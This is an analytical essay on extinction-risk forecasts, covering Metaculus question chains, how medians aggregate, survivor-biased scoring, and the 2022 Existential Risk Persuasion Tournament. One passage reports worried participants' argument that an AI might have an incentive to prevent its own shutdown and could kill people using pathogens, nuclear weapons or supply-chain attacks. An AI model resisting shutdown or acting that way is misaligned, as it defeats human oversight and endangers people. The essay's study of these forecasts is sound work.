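Near-extinction leaves up to 5% of humanity alive, about 400 million people at today's population. Tamay's essay uses the label "P(Extinction)" in formulas that compute the probability of near-extinction. In a reply to Dickens on 25 July 2025, a commenter called skmmcj used a simpler pair of questions that didn't separate catastrophes by cause. The community gave a 35% chance of a catastrophe and, if one occurred, a 10% chance that it would kill at least 95% of humanity, so the probability of near-extinction was 3.5%. The extinction question had by then risen to 0.5%. The 3.5% and 0.5% estimates are compatible if a collapse to 400 million people has a 14% chance of leading to extinction, because 14% of 3.5% is about 0.5%.

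This can be tested with the Metaculus question *Will extinction occur within 20 years of the human population falling* (2021), which concerns a fall below 400 million by 2100. Its forecast for extinction was 22% and 29% in two readings from around October 2025. The catastrophe question then stood at 33% and the 95% question still at 10%, so multiplying the three probabilities gives an extinction risk between 0.7% and 1.0%. The direct question stood at 1% that month, with about 1,800 forecasters, so with this chain there is almost no difference between the conditional and direct estimates left to explain.

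That agreement depends heavily on two questions with 43 and 44 forecasters, and estimating the risk cause by cause doesn't support it. In autumn 2025, forecasters gave AI a 27% chance of being the cause of a catastrophe and a 30% chance of near-extinction if it was, which contributes 8.1 percentage points to the chance that a catastrophe kills 95% of people. *Ragnarök Question Series* (Tamay, 2021) lists 20.6% and 23.9% for "other risks", which contributes another 4.9 points. Together, these two causes contribute 13 points, already above the 10% that forecasters gave when the question didn't name a cause.

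The forecasts also conflict more directly. In late October 2025, 76 forecasters on Metaculus gave a 2% chance that AI will cause the population to fall below 5,000 before 2100, twice the figure for extinction from all causes together. Both could be right only if somebody is still alive in 2100 in at least half of the futures where AI brings humanity below 5,000. This is possible, but it is hard to see why an AI that had killed more than 99.9999% of people would so often spare the rest. The difference between the two events explains most of the gap in the general chain but rather little of the gap for AI.

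### Different people answered

Most of the 1,800 people on the extinction question never answered the questions in the chain, whose opening catastrophe question had 413 forecasters in October 2025. In a 2021 comment on *some global catastrophic risk estimates*, the forecaster alexrjl warned that community predictions on related Metaculus questions "can be fairly inconsistent" because different people answer them, and a member of Metaculus's staff made the same point. Sempere added, under Dickens's post, that people interested in existential risk are more likely to forecast on it.

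The forecast on a question with few participants can also change a lot when only a few of them are active. At one point, probably in 2024, the question on near-extinction after an AI catastrophe had 226 forecasters, with a median of 68% and a mean of 60%, according to Tamay's *Ragnarök Question Series*. When the count reached 230, Metaculus showed a median of 57% and a mean of 55.5%. Even if all four new forecasters had entered 0%, a simple mean would have dropped only to 59%, so either earlier forecasters revised their answers or the site gave extra weight to recent ones, as it did in 2021. In both cases a few active people shifted the median by 11 points, and the probability for the AI branch changes in proportion.

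Dickens quotes another active forecaster, Linch, who said that one of his comments had arguably changed the community's estimates by about 10%. A single comment is less likely to move the extinction estimate, but small changes in percentage points matter more there. The median rose from 0.3% to 0.5% in twelve days in July 2025 and was 1% in October. No event in those months obviously tripled the risk of extinction, so comparing one question on a low day with another on a high day can easily produce an error of a factor of three.

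### Overlapping causes

Adding up the branches is correct only if each catastrophe has one cause and the century has at most one catastrophe. Neither is a safe assumption. Aird, who compiled the spreadsheet behind Metaforecast's records, pointed out that an engineered pandemic in 2060 could follow a nuclear catastrophe in 2030. In one undated set of community medians, the seven causes add up to 132%, including 34% for AI, 30% for nuclear war and 27% for bioengineering. Forecasters seem either to allow for some overlap or not to check their totals.

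Tamay measured how much this could matter. Let *x*ᵢ be the probability that cause *i* brings about near-extinction. If the causes exclude one another, the total is the sum of the *x*ᵢ, which gave him 3.67%. If they are independent, the total is

$$1-\prod_i (1-x_i),$$

which gave 3.64%. The two results nearly coincide because the chance of two near-extinctions in one century is tiny. In the most extreme case, every other near-extinction happens only in futures where AI causes one too. The total is then just the largest single branch, 2.6%, so the sum can exceed the true implied figure by about one percentage point at most.

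This bound accounts for overlap among the *x*ᵢ but takes each branch as given. If the 132% reflects careless answers about causes, the branches are too large, and scaling the shares back to 100% would lower the total by about a quarter. Overlap could therefore lower an implied 3.67% to between 2.6% and 2.8%, but not to anywhere near 0.3%.

### Medians do not multiply

The chain rule holds for the beliefs of one coherent person. It doesn't hold for the medians of a group, even if everyone in the group is coherent and everyone answers every question. Suppose that three forecasters hold these views:

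| | Catastrophe by 2100 | 95% loss, given a catastrophe | Near-extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecaster A | 35% | 2% | 0.7% |
| Forecaster B | 5% | 10% | 0.5% |
| Forecaster C | 60% | 50% | 30% |
| Median | 35% | 10% | 0.7% |

Each person's last figure is the product of the other two, so each person's answers are consistent. The medians of the first two columns, which are the ones skmmcj used, multiply to 3.5%. But a site that asked the three people directly about near-extinction would display a median of 0.7%, a fifth of that. The results differ because a median ignores how far out the extreme answers are, and because different people hold the middle position in different columns.

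Averages would not fix this. The mean of the last column is 10.4%, while the means of the other two columns multiply to 6.9%. The product is lower because forecaster C is the most pessimistic on both questions. Someone who wants the group's view of near-extinction has to multiply each person's answers and then combine the products, which requires the same people on every question and access to their individual forecasts.

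Real answers are skewed enough for this to matter. Tamay's *Ragnarök Question Series* reports that in October 2024 the median chance of near-extinction after a climate disaster was 1% and the mean was 6.6%. After a nuclear catastrophe, Metaculus had a median of 5% and a mean of 11.2%. Answers to the direct question are even more skewed, with a median of 1% and a mean of 7% or 8% in Metaforecast's record. If Metaculus had displayed means, the extinction forecast would have been about twice Tamay's 3.67% for near-extinction, and readers would have complained of a contradiction in the opposite direction. The skew probably explains more of the mismatch than any defect in the forecasters' reasoning.

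### When only survivors collect points

Forecasters may also have a reason to report something other than what they believe. For a person who believes that the probability of extinction is *q* but enters *p*, the expected Brier score is normally *q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*². The first term is the penalty for having given too little probability to an extinction that happened. Nobody would be around to impose it, so what remains is

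$$(1-q)\,p^2,$$

which is smallest at *p* = 0 for every *q* below 1. The log score has the same problem. Without the Yes term the expected score is (1 − *q*) ln(1 − *p*), and it too is best at *p* = 0. A forecaster who thinks that extinction is 90% likely and one who thinks that it is impossible would both do best by entering the lowest number that the site accepts.

The temptation is much greater for pessimists. Answering honestly worsens the expected Brier score by (1 − *q*)*q*², which is about 0.0001 for someone who believes 1%, 0.009 for someone who believes 10%, and 0.125 for someone who believes 50%. If people responded to this incentive, the high forecasts would disappear first and the remaining answers would show a false consensus. Traders in extinction shares face a similar distortion.

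Conditional questions have a milder defect. Metaculus can score the question on near-extinction after an AI catastrophe only if such a catastrophe happens, which has a probability of about 10% on the August 2025 medians. If *c* is that probability, a forecaster who believes *q* but enters *p* loses *c*(*p* − *q*)² on average. Forecasters still get the best expected score by entering what they believe, but a careless answer loses them only a tenth as much as on an ordinary question, which makes the answers noisier without pushing them up or down. Metaculus might also not survive a Yes, which would add some of the pull towards zero. The opening catastrophe question is much less affected, since a forecasting site could survive the loss of a tenth of humanity. Strategic answers would therefore lower forecasts on the direct question more than those at the start of the chain, which is the direction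 of the gap that Dickens found.

Forecasters noticed this. Linch quoted a commenter on the extinction question who recommended assigning "the lowest possible probability" and called the comment "pseudo humorous". Linch suspected that a number of people took such advice seriously or were flippant about accuracy for other reasons. Another commenter, Pablo, replied that the strategy had little expected benefit. He put the chance that Metaculus exists in 2100 at 6%, the chance that a given user is alive then at 1%, and the chance that such a user still cares about the points at 15%. Multiplied together, these give a chance of about 1 in 10,000, so even a slight preference for accuracy should outweigh the expected gain. Linch thought the chance of being alive was somewhat higher than 1%.

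Pablo's estimate implies that forecasters can expect no reward for cheating, and also that they can expect no more from spending a week on the question than from spending ten seconds. Metaculus appeals to good faith in the question's fine print, and has to rely on it for effort as well as honesty. Pablo also conceded that his argument fails over shorter horizons. A forecaster who expects to be alive and on the site in 2030 has a real reason to understate the risk of extinction by then.

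The spread of answers limits how much cheating there could have been. With a median of 1% and a middle half from 0.1% to 8% in early 2025, a quarter of the forecasters on the extinction question had entered 8% or more, which nobody would do for points. Now suppose that a share *f* of all forecasters entered a token minimum of 0.1% or less. The median of the honest ones would then lie a fraction (1 + *f*)/2 of the way up the full list. If a quarter were cheating, that is the 62.5th percentile, somewhere between 1% and 8%. If half were, it is the 75th percentile, which is 8%. More than half is impossible, because the overall median would then have been at the minimum too. (This ignores any extra weight on recent forecasts.)

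So strategic answers could have hidden an honest median several times higher than 1%, but only if a large share of the forecasters gave them. Many people sincerely believe that extinction this century is very unlikely, so low answers are not evidence of strategy, and nobody can tell the strategic answers from the sincere ones by looking at the distribution alone. The good-faith appeal has clearly worked on at least half of the forecasters and may have worked on nearly all of them.

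### Faults in ordinary scoring

Scoring can reward forecasters for misreporting their probabilities even on questions that don't involve extinction. Sempere and Lawsen (2021), in *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms*, examined Metaculus, Good Judgment Open and CSET-Foretell, a site for questions on technology and security. They found a forecaster on CSET-Foretell who openly wrote that he would get many points if a question about antitrust lawsuits resolved Yes, and that by the time it could resolve No he probably "wouldn't care". He therefore had a reason to forecast too high, whereas someone forecasting extinction has a reason to go too low, because they can only receive points if the answer is No. This is one case, but the forecaster was in the site's top 1%, which shows that skilled forecasters sometimes do answer for the reward.

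Good Judgment Open had a defect in the rule itself. It averaged a forecaster's Brier score over the life of a question, and an early Yes shortens that life. The forecasts made just before an early Yes therefore count in full, while after a late No the same forecasts would be a small part of a long average. Sempere and Lawsen take an event with a 10% chance of happening within two weeks, on a question that otherwise resolves No after a year. A forecaster who enters *p* for those two weeks and 0% afterwards expects a score of

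$$0.1\,(1-p)^2 + 0.9\cdot\tfrac{2}{52}\,p^2,$$

which is lowest at *p* = 74%, although the forecaster believes 10%. For a 1% chance confined to the first day of a two-year question, they report that the best answer is 99.86%. The same calculation actually gives about 88%, which is still a remarkable thing to enter when one believes 1%. Any site that averages in this way has this fault, and the danger is greatest on questions about sudden disasters, which can resolve Yes at any moment but No only at the deadline.

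Rankings also influence which questions people answer. If a site ranks forecasters by average Brier score, where lower is better, someone with an average of 0.09 should avoid every question with a true probability between 10% and 90%, even if they know that probability exactly. An extinction question is attractive under this rule because an honest forecast of 1% has an expected score of 0.0099. If the site instead ranks people by how far they beat the crowd on average, the same question isn't worth answering. When the crowd's forecast is 1%, a forecaster who is certain of No can gain only 0.0001, while Sempere and Lawsen observe that good forecasters tend to gain 0.05 or more per question. Neither rule attracts the people who know most about the subject. These incentives result from averaging, so they apply wherever a site still ranks people that way.

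Prizes for the top few places give forecasters another reason to gamble. In simulations with Metaculus's 2021 scoring rule, a perfect forecaster competing against 30 rivals over five questions finished in the top three 13.5% of the time when reporting honestly and 17.3% of the time when distorting two answers. The benefit had mostly disappeared by about ten questions, so this is a problem for small tournaments and gives little reason to suspect distorted answers on an extinction question that has been open since 2017.

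Competition also discourages sharing, because a forecaster whose argument improves a rival's forecast loses relative standing. Half of the ten highest-ranked Metaculus forecasters in 2021 had commented on fewer than 10% of the questions they answered. One top-ten forecaster told Sempere and Lawsen that he commented less after realising that it was better for him not to share. Any contest that ranks people against one another creates this incentive, whatever its scoring formula. The incentive is particularly harmful on extinction questions, where the reasoning is more useful than the score because forecasters will never receive a score.

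The fault most relevant to the chain of questions is the reward for copying other forecasters. Under the Metaculus points system of 2021, forecasters generally lost points only by being both confident and wrong, so they benefited from answering as many questions as possible. One of the two authors, himself among the site's top 50, judged that a newcomer who entered the community median on every question could reach the top 100 within a few months. His estimate depends on that formula and shouldn't be applied to later scoring rules. But someone who copies 1% on extinction, 2% on AI leaving fewer than 5,000 people, and 35% on a catastrophe reinforces all three medians without comparing them. Metaculus scores each question separately, so a forecaster who reconciles them gets no extra points for doing so.

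## The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

Forecasters on Metaculus pick the questions they like, gain little by explaining their answers, and can't expect a reward for a good forecast of extinction. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which Ezra Karger runs with Josh Rosenberg and the psychologist Philip Tetlock, tried to fix these problems with its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. FRI recruited a fixed group of people, offered prizes for good arguments as well as accurate forecasts, and found a way to score forecasts for 2100 without waiting until then. The organisers also wanted to know whether specialists and skilled generalists could persuade each other, and found that they mostly couldn't.

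### Participants and questions

The tournament ran from June to October 2022 with 169 forecasters. About half were superforecasters, generalists with a record of accurate forecasts on events up to two years ahead. The others were experts on AI, nuclear weapons, biology, climate or existential risk in general. Rose Hadshar, in a post written with the institute, gives 80 superforecasters and 89 experts. She has probably swapped the two figures, because her tables contain answers from 88 superforecasters.

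Over four stages, the participants refined their forecasts and wrote up their reasons in teams. For each cause of disaster, the organisers asked for the probability of a catastrophe (more than 10% of humanity dead within five years) and of extinction (fewer than 5,000 people left) by 2030, 2050 and 2100. They asked about the total risk separately instead of adding up the causes. They left questions about natural and engineered pathogens for a survey after the tournament, because FRI's funders feared that discussing them would spread dangerous information.

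The question on nuclear catastrophe, for example, asked forecasters to estimate the chance that, within some five-year period, nuclear incidents would kill "more than 10% of humans alive at the beginning of that period". Five years is long enough to include a famine after the war but excludes slow attrition. The psychiatrist Scott Alexander points out on his blog, Astral Codex Ten, that the Black Death and the Mongol conquests each killed about a fifth of humanity but took decades, so it is unclear whether anything in recorded history would count.

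Deaths count if they would have been extremely unlikely without the substantial involvement of nuclear weapons in the year before the event. This is close to Good Judgment Open's necessary-cause test, with a time limit added. Deaths from a nuclear winter count, but deaths in a 2060 war over borders redrawn by a nuclear exchange in 2040 would not. The criteria don't define when "the event" begins, which could matter for a famine that lasts several years. The five-year period must end before the deadline, so if a war breaks out just before 2100 and most of its victims starve afterwards, the question resolves No. If reasonable people disagree about the outcome, a panel of experts decides.

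Below the criteria, the organisers listed earlier estimates, including Ord's 1 in 1,000 for an existential catastrophe from nuclear war and the Oxford conference's 1% for extinction. Aird had hoped to dilute the influence of these sources. The superforecasters' final median for nuclear extinction, 0.074%, is close to Ord's figure. They may have reached it independently, or they may have started from his number and adjusted it slightly.

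### Rewarding predictions of other people's forecasts

For deadlines after 2030, the tournament used *reciprocal scoring*. Each forecaster gave their own probability and predicted what the superforecasters and the experts would answer. Forecasters scored better the closer their predictions were to the groups' actual answers.

Suppose the medians are 0.38% for superforecasters and 3% for experts, as they were for extinction caused by AI by 2100. The table compares the errors of two invented forecasters, in squared percentage points.

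| | Own forecast | Prediction for superforecasters | Prediction for experts | Total squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dana | 10% | 0.5% | 4% | 0.12² + 1² = 1.01 |
| Evan | 0.1% | 0.2% | 1% | 0.18² + 2² = 4.03 |

Dana wins, although her own forecast is far above both medians, because the calculation doesn't use anyone's own forecast. The organisers can pay her at once, so being unable to collect a prize after extinction gives her no reason to understate the risk. But the prize rewards her for predicting what other people think, not directly for being right about extinction. The organisers hope that people who are good at predicting others' views are also good at judging what will happen.

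Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021), in *Reciprocal Scoring*, had proposed a stricter version, in which each forecaster enters a single number and earns more the closer it is to the median of a separate team. They model the forecaster's payoff as

$$U=-\alpha(f-\theta)^2-\pi(f-\bar f)^2-C(e).$$

Here *f* is her forecast, *θ* is the truth, *f̄* is the average of the other forecasts, and *C*(*e*) is the cost of her effort. The weight *α* measures how much she cares about the truth for its own sake, and *π* is the size of the prize. Her best forecast is a weighted average of what she expects the truth to be and what she expects others to enter:

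$$f=\frac{\alpha\,E[\theta]+\pi\,E[\bar f]}{\alpha+\pi}.$$

If everyone's evidence is independent and unbiased, these two expectations are equal, so she does best by reporting her honest estimate. A bigger prize then gives her more reason to gather better evidence.

Under the same formula, the method can preserve a shared error. Suppose the true risk is 5%, everyone else believes it is 1%, and one forecaster knows both facts. If the prize matters three times as much to her as the truth, her best forecast is (5% + 3 × 1%)/4, or 2%. A larger prize would move her forecast closer to 1%. In the 2022 tournament, Dana could avoid this distortion by entering 5% as her own forecast and 1% as her prediction of the others' forecasts. But the shared error returns if readers give extra weight to the forecasts of people who scored well.

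Karger and colleagues also worry that forecasters will put in too little effort. In their example, three people estimate how many deaths pandemics will cause over the next century and win a prize only if they agree. They could all enter 0 without doing any work, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious modelling. Each answer is stable, because anyone who deviates alone loses the prize. To rule out the low-effort answers, they assume that one forecaster always does the work, that the others know this, and that everyone who does the work expects others who do it to reach the same answer. That last assumption is plausible for next month's oil price but doubtful for extinction, on which diligent people differ by orders of magnitude.

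Private knowledge causes a related problem. A forecaster who has read an obscure article has reason to ignore it if the other team hasn't seen it. The proposed remedy is large teams, because if each of 50 people has an independent 10% chance of finding the article, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. This works for an article, but experts are invited for judgements that take years of technical experience to form, and those are much harder to pass on.

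The main evidence for reciprocal scoring comes from an experiment in June 2021. Karger and colleagues asked 1,284 online participants to forecast ten quantities, including COVID-19 cases, temperatures and oil prices, less than four weeks ahead. They promised $100 each to five people in each of three groups: the five closest to the real outcomes in the first, the five closest to a panel of superforecasters in the second (reciprocal scoring), and five drawn at random in the third. The median errors were −0.53, −0.52 and −0.34 respectively, on a standardised scale where lower is better. Reciprocal scoring therefore improved accuracy about as much as scoring against real outcomes did, though it did slightly worse (−0.51 against −0.61) on a second measure that used each person's whole range of forecasts.

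But the superforecasters on the panel were the most accurate group in that experiment, at −0.87, so predicting them and predicting reality were almost the same task. The result therefore provides little evidence about questions on which the panel might be badly wrong. In their 2022 proposal for tournaments on existential risk, Karger and colleagues call such measures a "silver standard" and would trust them only after they had been shown to reduce noise or bias, or to predict real outcomes.

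### What the forecasters expected by 2100

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* (2023) gives the headline totals, and Hadshar gives the figures for AI. All numbers below are medians, and the experts in the last three rows specialize in the cause concerned.

| Outcome by 2100 | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause | 9% | 20% |
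| Extinction from any cause | 1% | 6% |
| Catastrophe caused by AI | 2.13% | 12% |
| Extinction caused by AI | 0.38% | 3% |
| Extinction caused by nuclear weapons | 0.074% | 0.55% |

The superforecasters and AI experts differed most, proportionally, on the risk of AI causing extinction by 2030. The superforecasters put the probability at one in a million and the AI experts at one in 5,000, a 200-fold difference. The difference shrinks to about 37-fold for extinction by 2050 and 8-fold by 2100.

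Dividing each group's median for extinction by its median for catastrophe gives a rough estimate of the chance that an AI catastrophe would kill nearly everyone. It is rough because the ratio of two medians isn't necessarily the median ratio. The estimate is 18% for superforecasters and 25% for experts, so the groups roughly agreed on this chance and disagreed mainly about whether an AI catastrophe would happen. The superforecasters' ratio is only about 2% for nuclear weapons and below 1% for pathogens. The medians from the 2008 Oxford conference show the same contrast between pandemics and AI.

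These figures are less precise than their decimal places suggest. The superforecasters' medians for extinction from AI, nuclear weapons, pathogens and natural causes add up to 0.47%, less than half of the 1% they gave for extinction from any cause. Other causes could explain the gap, but so could skewed answers or a habit of rounding to 1%. The medians also depend on who is counted. When FRI recalculated the AI median using only the original forecasts of the 78 superforecasters who later answered a follow-up survey, it fell from 0.38% to 0.225%. In a linked survey of the public, answers given as odds were six orders of magnitude lower than answers given as percentages, although an FRI employee replied that experts and superforecasters are probably less sensitive to the format.

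According to Astral Codex Ten, Metaculus forecasters, another practised crowd, put the chance of a similarly defined global catastrophe at 30% in the summer of 2022, more than three times the superforecasters' 9%. Like Sempere, Alexander suspects that Metaculus attracts people who already worry about existential risk. If he is right, the choice of forecasters matters at least as much as the method of scoring them.

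The disagreement had little effect on priorities. In surveys before and after the tournament, both groups gave AI the largest share of an extra $10,000 and of 100 new researchers' time. The only exception was that, in the later survey, the superforecasters put nuclear risk first when dividing $50 billion in a world without any existing spending.

### Four months without agreement

FRI reports that few participants changed their minds, even among the most active, although they could earn money for persuading others. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), the version published in the *International Journal of Forecasting*, concludes that neither side materially changed the other's views.

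The participants' arguments explain some of this. Sceptics thought that killing everyone would be extremely difficult logistically, and that an AI would have little reason to hunt down millions of people in remote places. The more worried participants argued that an AI could use engineered pathogens, nuclear weapons or attacks on supply chains, that it might have an incentive to prevent its own shutdown, and that it might need to succeed only once. But the difficulty of reaching remote people is a reason to doubt extinction, not the death of a tenth of humanity, and the groups disagreed almost as much about AI catastrophe (a factor of 5.6) as about AI extinction (a factor of 8).

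Different expectations about when powerful AI will arrive don't explain much of the gap either. In the follow-up survey, FRI asked participants to assume that artificial general intelligence would exist by 2070. The superforecasters' median for extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%, and the experts' from 2% to 6%, which narrowed the gap from nine-fold to six-fold. Most of the disagreement evidently concerned what such AI would do, though the comparison is slightly imprecise because the survey didn't define extinction and asked about extinction from any cause.

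Karger and colleagues suggest in the journal article that participants may have kept disagreeing because they looked for evidence that confirmed their views. Sharing evidence for four months should bring people closer together if they weigh it carefully, but not necessarily if they seek confirmation, especially when no outcome will prove them wrong for decades. In support, the article reports that those most worried about AI made particularly extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run, and overestimated how worried the others were. This is suggestive, but the overestimate could also arise because people who work on AI risk spend their time with others who share their concern.

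Some participants criticized the tournament's format. Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster unusually worried about AI, wrote in an account quoted by Astral Codex Ten that the debate was spread thinly over 59 questions and stopped being productive after a couple of weeks. He said he met nobody with substantial expertise in machine learning and that many superforecasters dismissed recent AI progress as hype. Other participants, commenting on FRI's announcement, said that feedback in the written discussions could take more than a week and that teams consisted of about a dozen mostly anonymous usernames. One had wanted to set up calls.

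These complaints are credible, but a better format might not have produced agreement. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a smaller follow-up that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2023. Sceptical and concerned forecasters still converged very little, although Karger told 80,000 Hours that they had spent perhaps 50 to 100 hours on the subject.

### Who counted as an expert

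FRI had trouble recruiting experts, who were volunteers, and 51% of them dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. Two analysts sorted applicants by their publications and work history, and a third settled disagreements. About 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Existential risk is a leading cause in that movement. FRI warned that the experts were not representative of their fields.

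This selection probably raised the experts' estimates for AI. A commenter on the announcement adds that any specialist willing to spend months debating existential risk with strangers is likely to be unusually open to strange ideas. But selection through effective altruism doesn't explain the results on nuclear weapons. If the experts had adopted the movement's best-known estimates, their median should have been near Ord's 0.1% for existential catastrophe from nuclear war. Their median for extinction alone was 0.55%, more than five times as high. The tournament had only about ten nuclear experts, though, so replacing two or three of them could have changed that median a lot.

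The expert median is therefore good evidence of what concerned specialists thought in 2022, and poor evidence of what specialists in general thought.

### Does a good record justify trust?

Participants who were best at predicting other people's forecasts, as measured by their reciprocal scores, gave lower probabilities of catastrophe and extinction for every source of risk. Among the top fifth of superforecasters by reciprocal score, the median probability of extinction caused by AI by 2100 was 0.088%, compared with 0.38% for all superforecasters. Among the top fifth of AI experts it was 0.24%, compared with 3% for all AI experts, though that top fifth had only five people. If a high reciprocal score is a sign of good judgement, this is a reason to believe the lower numbers.

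FRI suggested that interpretation but also gave a good reason to doubt it. Superforecasters and experts were about equally good at predicting the experts' forecasts. The superforecasters scored higher overall only because they were better at predicting other superforecasters' forecasts. Superforecasters are a fairly small social group whose members have spent years discussing forecasts with one another, so their advantage might come from familiarity with each other's views.

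The optimists may also have scored better for an arithmetic reason. When a group's median is 0.38%, a guess of 0% is off by only 0.38 percentage points, while a guess of 5% is off by 4.62. People tend to assume that others think as they do, so worried forecasters will often guess too high and unworried ones too low. If errors are measured in percentage points, the worried forecasters then lose far more. Low estimates could therefore go with high scores even if both camps understood the world equally well.

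Not all forecasters with strong records give low estimates of AI risk. Another commenter notes that Metaculus and the forecasting group Samotsvety both stood out in Alexander's 2023 forecasting contest and gave higher estimates of AI risk than the tournament's superforecasters. The commenter admits that this is a tiny, hand-picked sample.

### What the first resolved questions showed

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had an answer. The Forecasting Research Institute presumably counts each deadline as a separate question, unlike McCluskey. Its *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate, and that both were much more accurate than educated members of the public.

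Both groups underestimated AI progress. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* (2025) gives the probabilities each group had assigned to the results AI systems achieved on three standard tests and at the International Mathematical Olympiad. AI systems reached gold-medal level at the Olympiad in July 2025.

| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
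| MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU (knowledge of many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY (reading long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Mathematical Olympiad gold | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The experts did better on every row. The four results are clearly related, since all of them depended on how quickly language models improved. Treated as a single surprise, they favour the experts' view of AI progress by something like 2 or 4 to 1. If they were independent, multiplying the ratios between the two columns would give odds of about 65 to 1.

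On climate technology, experts were less accurate than superforecasters because they expected more change. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the median superforecaster had expected 0.32 million and the median expert 0.60 million. Across all the resolved questions, the most and least accurate groups differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant.

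Individual participants also failed to beat two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other continuing the current trend. FRI attributes this partly to questions about unlikely events that didn't happen. Predicting no change scores well on such questions, just as a 0% forecast of extinction gets the best score in any year when extinction doesn't happen.

The most relevant finding for the extinction forecasts is that accuracy on 38 short-run questions, about things like test scores and hydrogen prices, had almost no correlation with beliefs about long-run risk. None of the correlations was statistically significant. These data therefore give no reason to trust the superforecasters' 1% because of their record, or the experts' 6% because they had judged AI better. This doesn't mean that the two totals are equally plausible.

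The misses on AI still give some reason to raise the superforecasters' estimates, which were based partly on their expectation of slower progress. In 2022 they gave only a 1% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom, the organisers' named judge, would affirm by 2030 that artificial general intelligence exists. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, they gave 20.5% by 2050 and 74.8% by 2100. But their conditional forecasts support only a limited increase from faster progress alone. Their median for extinction rose to 1% when they assumed such AI by 2070, still well below the experts' unconditional figure. In 2023 Alexander instead scaled the superforecasters' 2.13% for AI catastrophe by the rise in Metaculus's estimate over the previous year, and got about 5%. When the institute asked a few participants again in May 2023, after the releases of ChatGPT and GPT-4, most kept their original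 forecasts.

The tournament's forecasts stopped on 31 October 2022, so they can't show how the full group would answer now. In a 2025 post, FRI announced a panel of experts who will forecast AI progress repeatedly, along with research on improving forecasts of very unlikely events. More of the tournament's questions resolve in 2030, including the one about Bostrom, which could distinguish much more clearly between the groups' views of AI. The extinction questions due that year can't do this, because if humanity survives, the log score will favour the superforecasters' 0.0001% over the AI experts' 0.02% by only about 0.0002 nats.

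## How wording and answer scale change the stated probability

The tournament's forecasters gave their answers as percentages. Alongside the tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed 912 members of the public, all college graduates and largely from the UK and the US, who answered a subset of the same questions, also in percentages. Their median probability of human extinction by 2100 was 5%, compared with 1% for the superforecasters and 6% for the experts. When the institute surveyed the same sample again using a different answer format, the median was 1 in 15 million, 750,000 times lower.

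### One sample, two formats

In the follow-up, the institute first showed respondents ten events with their odds, including a coin landing tails (1 in 2), dying from lightning in one's lifetime (1 in 300,000) and a random newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million). Respondents then filled in X to give each risk a "1-in-X" chance.

| Median answer for 2100 | As a percentage | As odds, after the examples | Ratio |
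|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction from any cause | 5% | 1 in 15 million | 750,000 |
| Extinction caused by AI | 2% | 1 in 30 million | 600,000 |

The follow-up both added examples and asked for odds instead of percentages, so it can't show which change lowered the answers. Respondents may have used the examples as a guide to how small a number to give for a rare event. The median answer of 1 in 15 million is suspiciously close to the 1 in 10 million in the presidential example. Alternatively, the switch to odds may have lowered the answers, because people mostly see odds used for lotteries and percentages for elections. One reader remarked that 0.1% feels low while "1 in a thousand" feels high, though the two are equal.

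Another reader proposed an experiment to test whether the rare-event examples or the odds format contributes more to the tiny estimates. One group would see the rare events as percentages (0.0003% for lightning) and answer in percentages. The other would see common events as odds, such as a 1 in 6 chance of rolling a five, and answer in odds. The first group should give the tiny estimates if the examples matter more, and the second group should if the odds format matters more.

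The lower figure isn't obviously closer to what people believe, since most respondents probably had no stable number in mind under either format. Nor is it obviously closer to the truth. A 1 in 15 million risk between 2022 and 2100 is about 1 in 1.2 billion a year, and at that rate humanity could expect to last more than a billion years. Mammal species typically last about one million years. Humans are far more widespread than most mammals, but that alone seems unlikely to make them a thousand times safer, even without counting the added risk from nuclear weapons.

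The relative sizes of their estimates changed much less. The median for AI was 40% of the median for all causes in the first format and 50% in the second, even though the median for all causes fell by almost six orders of magnitude.

An employee of the institute, speaking personally, said its staff were surprised by the size of the effect and had given little thought to this kind of framing when they designed the tournament. He expected a smaller effect on the tournament's participants, because most of the experts already had considered views and superforecasters are more fluent in probability. That seems right, but a smaller effect could still be large, as a commenter replied. If asking for odds lowered the superforecasters' answers by three orders of magnitude and the experts' by four, the medians of 1% and 6% would become 0.001% and 0.0006%, and the experts would be the less worried group.

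### When 50% means "I don't know"

People often say "fifty-fifty" when they have no idea, and some write 50% when a survey requires a number. In experiments published in 1999, the psychologists Baruch Fischhoff and Wändi Bruine de Bruin found that respondents were more likely to answer "50%" when they had to come up with a number unaided than when they marked a printed scale from 0 to 100. A real belief in even chances shouldn't depend on whether there is a scale on the page, so some of the people who answered "50%" must have meant that they didn't know.

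The habit can greatly inflate estimates of rare disasters. In a US survey that Fischhoff and colleagues analysed in 2000, 15- and 16-year-olds put their chance of dying within the next year at nearly 20% on average, when the true figure was below 0.1%. A cluster of answers at exactly 50% caused part of the excess.

Answers of 50% from people who don't know distort the mean much more than the median. Suppose 90 people believe extinction has a 1% chance and another 10 write 50% because they don't know. The mean is 5.9%, but the median is still 1%. The mean is therefore riskier to quote from any survey of people who have never thought about the question, though the median can also be wrong if the whole group's answers shift upwards.

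### The pull towards equal shares

Someone who has no idea which of several outcomes will occur may start by giving each the same probability and then adjust, usually too little. Their answer then depends on how the question divides the possibilities, an effect psychologists call *partition dependence*. A Yes/No question has only two options, so the starting point is one half.

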